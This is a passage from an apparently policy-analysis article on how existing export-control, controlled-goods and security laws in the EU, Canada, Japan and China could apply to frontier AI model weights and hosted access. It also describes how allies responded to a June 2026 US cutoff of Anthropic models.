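The regulation defines military end-use narrowly, as building the item into military equipment or using certain machines, components or unfinished products to make such equipment. The definition does not include espionage. The US Commerce Department's stated worry was that foreign military-intelligence services might get hold of a model. A European authority with that worry would struggle to write the same letter under Article 4 unless it could link the model to a weapon or another military item.

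Article 4 does impose one duty to report without being asked. If a Paris developer plans to send closed weights to a customer abroad and learns that the customer wants them for a nuclear missile programme, it must notify the French authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), 15 member states and parts of Belgium also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion, but France and Germany do not. Both rules depend on what the developer knows or suspects about its customer, so a company with a very capable model and no suspicious customers has nothing to report.

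The regulation has no general deemed-export rule, but it treats technical help given to a temporary visitor from outside the EU as "technical assistance". This can require a licence if the help relates to a listed item and the provider has been told of a forbidden use. A separate control on surveillance products covers items specially designed for covert surveillance, so it does not cover a general-purpose model.

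### National lists in the European Union

Article 9 gives each member state a broader power to ban exports of an unlisted item, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. The state must tell the European Commission and the other members its precise reasons, but does not need their approval. Nineteen member states have taken measures under this article, according to the Official Journal.

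Germany's list includes both equipment for making advanced chips and software that reconstructs a chip's design from microscope images. A July 2026 compilation added lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that Finland's list covers high-performance chips of the kinds used to train AI models, but it mentions no entry for the models themselves.

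France, home of Mistral, probably the EU's best-known model developer, could add closed weights above a computation threshold to its national control list and require a licence to export them, much as BIS did. Other EU members could then use the French list under Article 10. If a company in Berlin wanted to export weights that matched the French entry, the German authority could require a licence after telling the company that the weights might be meant for a use that threatened public security. Other members would therefore have to apply the French entry one exporter at a time.

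A licensing authority would learn mostly about the buyer. Under Article 12 (reproduced in Respectus' *EU*, 2024), applicants must tell the authority everything relevant, especially who will use the item, in which country and for what purpose. The authority could also ask how the developer trained the model, if that was relevant to its decision. Licences normally last up to two years, so a developer that kept exporting would have to apply again, but it would not have to report each new model it used at home.

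### Canada's register of controlled goods

Canada's Export and Import Permits Act lets the federal cabinet put goods and technology on an Export Control List. Exporters then need a permit to send them abroad, unless an exemption applies. In 2024 the cabinet added certain quantum computers and advanced chips without a new statute, and it could try to add model weights in the same way. Unlisted items can also need a permit if the exporter has reason to suspect someone will use them in weapons of mass destruction.

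The Act defines a transfer of technology as disposing of it, or disclosing its content, from a place in Canada to a place outside. Emailing listed weights to Brazil would clearly qualify. Showing them to a foreign employee in Toronto would not be a transfer, because the employee is still in Canada. Hosted access is more doubtful, since a model's answers do not usually disclose the content of its weights.

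Canada's official-secrets law, renamed the Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act in 2024, protects government secrets and makes it a crime to steal or pass on a trade secret for the benefit of a foreign state or a business that state controls. It would apply if an employee of a Toronto developer sold the company's model weights to a foreign intelligence service, but it does not let officials inspect the weights or stop the developer from selling them.

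The Controlled Goods Program comes much closer to the 2023 proposal. It operates under Canada's Defence Production Act, which is separate from the American Defense Production Act. No one in Canada may knowingly examine, possess or transfer a controlled good unless they are registered or exempt. Controlled goods are mainly weapons, other military equipment and related technical data. The rule applies even to companies that don't export.

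Applicants describe their business, its owners and the controlled goods they handle. Once registered, they must vet employees who have access to the goods, keep records, and report security breaches and changes to the information they gave. They may not pass a controlled good to anyone who is neither registered nor exempt. McKernon and colleagues wanted buyers to check that a model was registered. Canada's program requires suppliers to check that the buyer is registered or exempt, and an unregistered buyer also breaks the law by possessing the goods.

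If Canada treated closed frontier weights as controlled goods, a developer in Toronto would have to register before it could hold its own model, and so would any company it gave a copy to. Customers with hosted access would probably not have to register, because they don't possess the weights. Including open-weight models would be close to unworkable, since any student who knowingly downloaded one without registering would commit an offence.

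The program would also be a rather burdensome way to collect information. It is a licensing system for people and companies, in which officials assess whether each applicant is a security risk and may refuse to register it. The current forms cover military goods, not training data or test results. Canada could require AI developers to register without letting officials refuse them, but that would require new law.

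### Japan's controls on technology and information

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires permission to provide listed technology abroad or to non-residents. It treats computer programs as a form of technology, so Japanese officials could avoid some of the American argument about how to classify model weights. They would still need a list entry that described the model, and published technology is generally exempt.

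Since May 2022, Japan has also applied the rule to some residents under strong foreign influence, such as a researcher paid by a foreign government. This resembles the American deemed-export rule but depends more on a person's ties than on citizenship. It would not normally cover an ordinary Canadian employee who has settled in Tokyo.

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry can tell a supplier that it needs permission to provide unlisted technology if there is a weapons risk. Whether any of these rules cover hosted access depends on what it means to "provide" a program. A company that lets foreigners run its model on its own servers is arguably providing use of the program without handing over the program itself.

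The same Act requires many foreign investors to notify the government before buying into Japanese companies in sensitive industries, including software. The requirement can apply to a stake as small as 1% in a listed company, though investors who stay out of management are often exempt. Because the filing comes from the foreign investor, it would not reveal a model whose developer raised all its money in Japan.

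Japan's 2024 law on economic-security information, which took effect in May 2025, created security clearances for sensitive government-held information about infrastructure and supply chains. A ministry could use the law to protect its own tests of a model's ability to attack the power grid, and could share the results with a cleared company under contract. The ministry could not use it to classify a private developer's weights or demand to see them. The law would be most useful once a register existed, because it could protect some of the most sensitive entries.

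### China's powers over models and companies

China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers goods, technologies and services that affect national security. Because it covers services, it is easier to apply to hosted models than American law is, since officials would not have to show that a customer had received the model. The law also covers Chinese citizens and organisations that provide controlled items to foreigners, which could include a Beijing laboratory showing weights to a foreign researcher.

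Article 12 of China's export-control law requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or officials tell the exporter, that the export may endanger China's national security or interests. This covers much more than the weapons uses in Article 4 of the EU regulation. Officials may also impose temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years. A Chinese version of the June 2026 letter would therefore have a firmer legal basis than the American original.

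China's second system is a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, including some without an obvious military use. In August 2020 China added several AI technologies, including speech recognition and content recommendation systems. The United States was then trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok, and ByteDance would now need Beijing's permission to include its recommendation algorithm in any sale. In September 2025, when the two governments reached an outline agreement on TikTok, Chinese officials said they would review the export of TikTok's technology under Chinese law.

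In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology exports and overseas investment. Manus, which makes AI agents, was founded in China but had moved to Singapore. A company that develops its technology in China cannot count on avoiding these laws by moving its headquarters afterwards.

The TikTok and Manus cases were about selling businesses, and neither restricted the publication of a frontier model's weights. Chinese laboratories have continued to publish model weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to make the full weights public within days, according to National Law Review. If Beijing decided that such releases harmed its security, it could try to use existing laws to stop the next one, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

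These export laws give officials wide powers to inspect exporters' records, but they do not require a developer to describe every model. China's separate filing system for algorithms collects more of this information.

### How the five compare

The table covers the older laws described above, not laws written for AI. "Could" means officials would first have to add an entry, write a new order or send a notice.

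| Jurisdiction | Weights | Hosted access | What the developer must tell the state | Who is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Could list them, or block some transfers by letter or investment review | Could try to control it as technical assistance | Details of licensed exports; buyers notify some acquisitions | Developers with no controlled exports and no change of owner |
| European Union | Could list them nationally, or require a licence for weapons and some military uses | Unclear: depends on "making available" | Known weapons or military uses of a planned export | Developers with no suspicious customers, unless a member state lists weights |
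| Canada | Could list them for export, or try to treat them as controlled goods | Doubtful | Details of exports that need permits; full registration only for controlled goods | Developers of models that Canada has not listed |
| Japan | Could list them, or require permission because of a weapons risk | Unclear: depends on what "provide" means | Details of transfers that need permission; investors notify some stakes | Developers with no controlled transfers and no foreign investors |
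| China | Could list them, or require a licence on broad security grounds | Could control it as a service | Details of exports that need a licence | Developers that serve only Chinese users |

Of the seven requirements for a register, the five sets of laws mostly fail to meet the same ones. None has a public threshold for frontier models, requires notice before every deployment, or sets out a standard description of a model. They do better on penalties, which can include long prison sentences for serious export offences. Canada's program also bans unregistered possession and requires registrants to report changes, but it would need a new entry and new questions before officials could learn anything useful about AI from it.

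### Why a country without a frontier developer gains little

Export law gives a government power over sellers, and most countries only buy frontier models. When a hospital in Leeds uses a model hosted in Oregon, nobody in Britain has exported the model, so the British government cannot use a licence application to learn how the developer trained it. If the American government cuts off the hospital's access, the British government has no access to withhold in response.

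Nearly every country is in this position. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index in which the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and all 50 top-ranked models. Building data centres at home does little to change this, because the chips and often the models still come from abroad. About 70% of the national AI projects in the index have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

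Britain is a partial exception. Google DeepMind began in London, but Alphabet owns it, and Woodward and Rogoyski count its best models as American. If Britain added frontier weights and the technology for developing them to its export-control list, DeepMind's London staff might need a licence to send unpublished work to colleagues in California. Ministers could learn about the models from the licence applications, but the requirement would also obstruct research shared with a close ally, and Alphabet could respond by moving some of the work abroad.

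Export controls are more useful to countries that make something frontier developers need. The Netherlands controls exports of equipment for making advanced chips, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the Dutch company ASML's lead in that field could strengthen Europe's negotiating position. However, this leverage over hardware gives governments no information about a particular model.

A country that buys AI models has more power through rules on what companies may sell in its market. For example, the duty to notify the Commission under the European Union's AI Act also applies to American developers that sell in Europe. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to comply with such rules and to resist export restrictions. However, Anthropic's commercial interests did not prevent the shutdown of June 2026.

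### How allies responded to the June 2026 cutoff

Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the licence requirement applied to Anthropic. Customers usually had no remedy under their contracts, since Anthropic was obeying the law.

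The European Commission said it was studying the practical effects on European users. Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that emergency measures should "not be discriminatory against partners". He also called the episode a further illustration of why Europe needed greater technological sovereignty. The Commission had no export power of its own that could restore the service.

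At the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France was more blunt, speaking in front of President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that depended on them. His argument was that foreign customers who fear another shutdown will look for other suppliers.

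European researchers agreed that the cutoff was a warning but disagreed about the remedy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute did not think Europe could compete with models like Fable 5. He proposed securing access through contracts linked to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade threats.

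Röttger's view fits the economics better, at least for the next few years. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws roughly 25 to 35 times as much. They recommend that allies negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions before the next restriction. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and they acknowledge generalising from one episode. But the case for published criteria does not depend on their forecasts. The June 2026 letter had none, and allied governments could not have known in advance which models it would cover.

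A contract or diplomatic promise may still fail in a crisis, so Woodward and Rogoyski also want countries to keep open-weight models as a fallback. These models have improved quickly. In a joint British and American government test, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times with their safeguards switched off. Kimi K3 is also expensive to run, since its developer recommends at least 64 specialised processors.

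Countries that use open-weight models still depend partly on foreign governments. China could restrict future releases, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store copies of the weights on machines they control and to practise switching to those copies.
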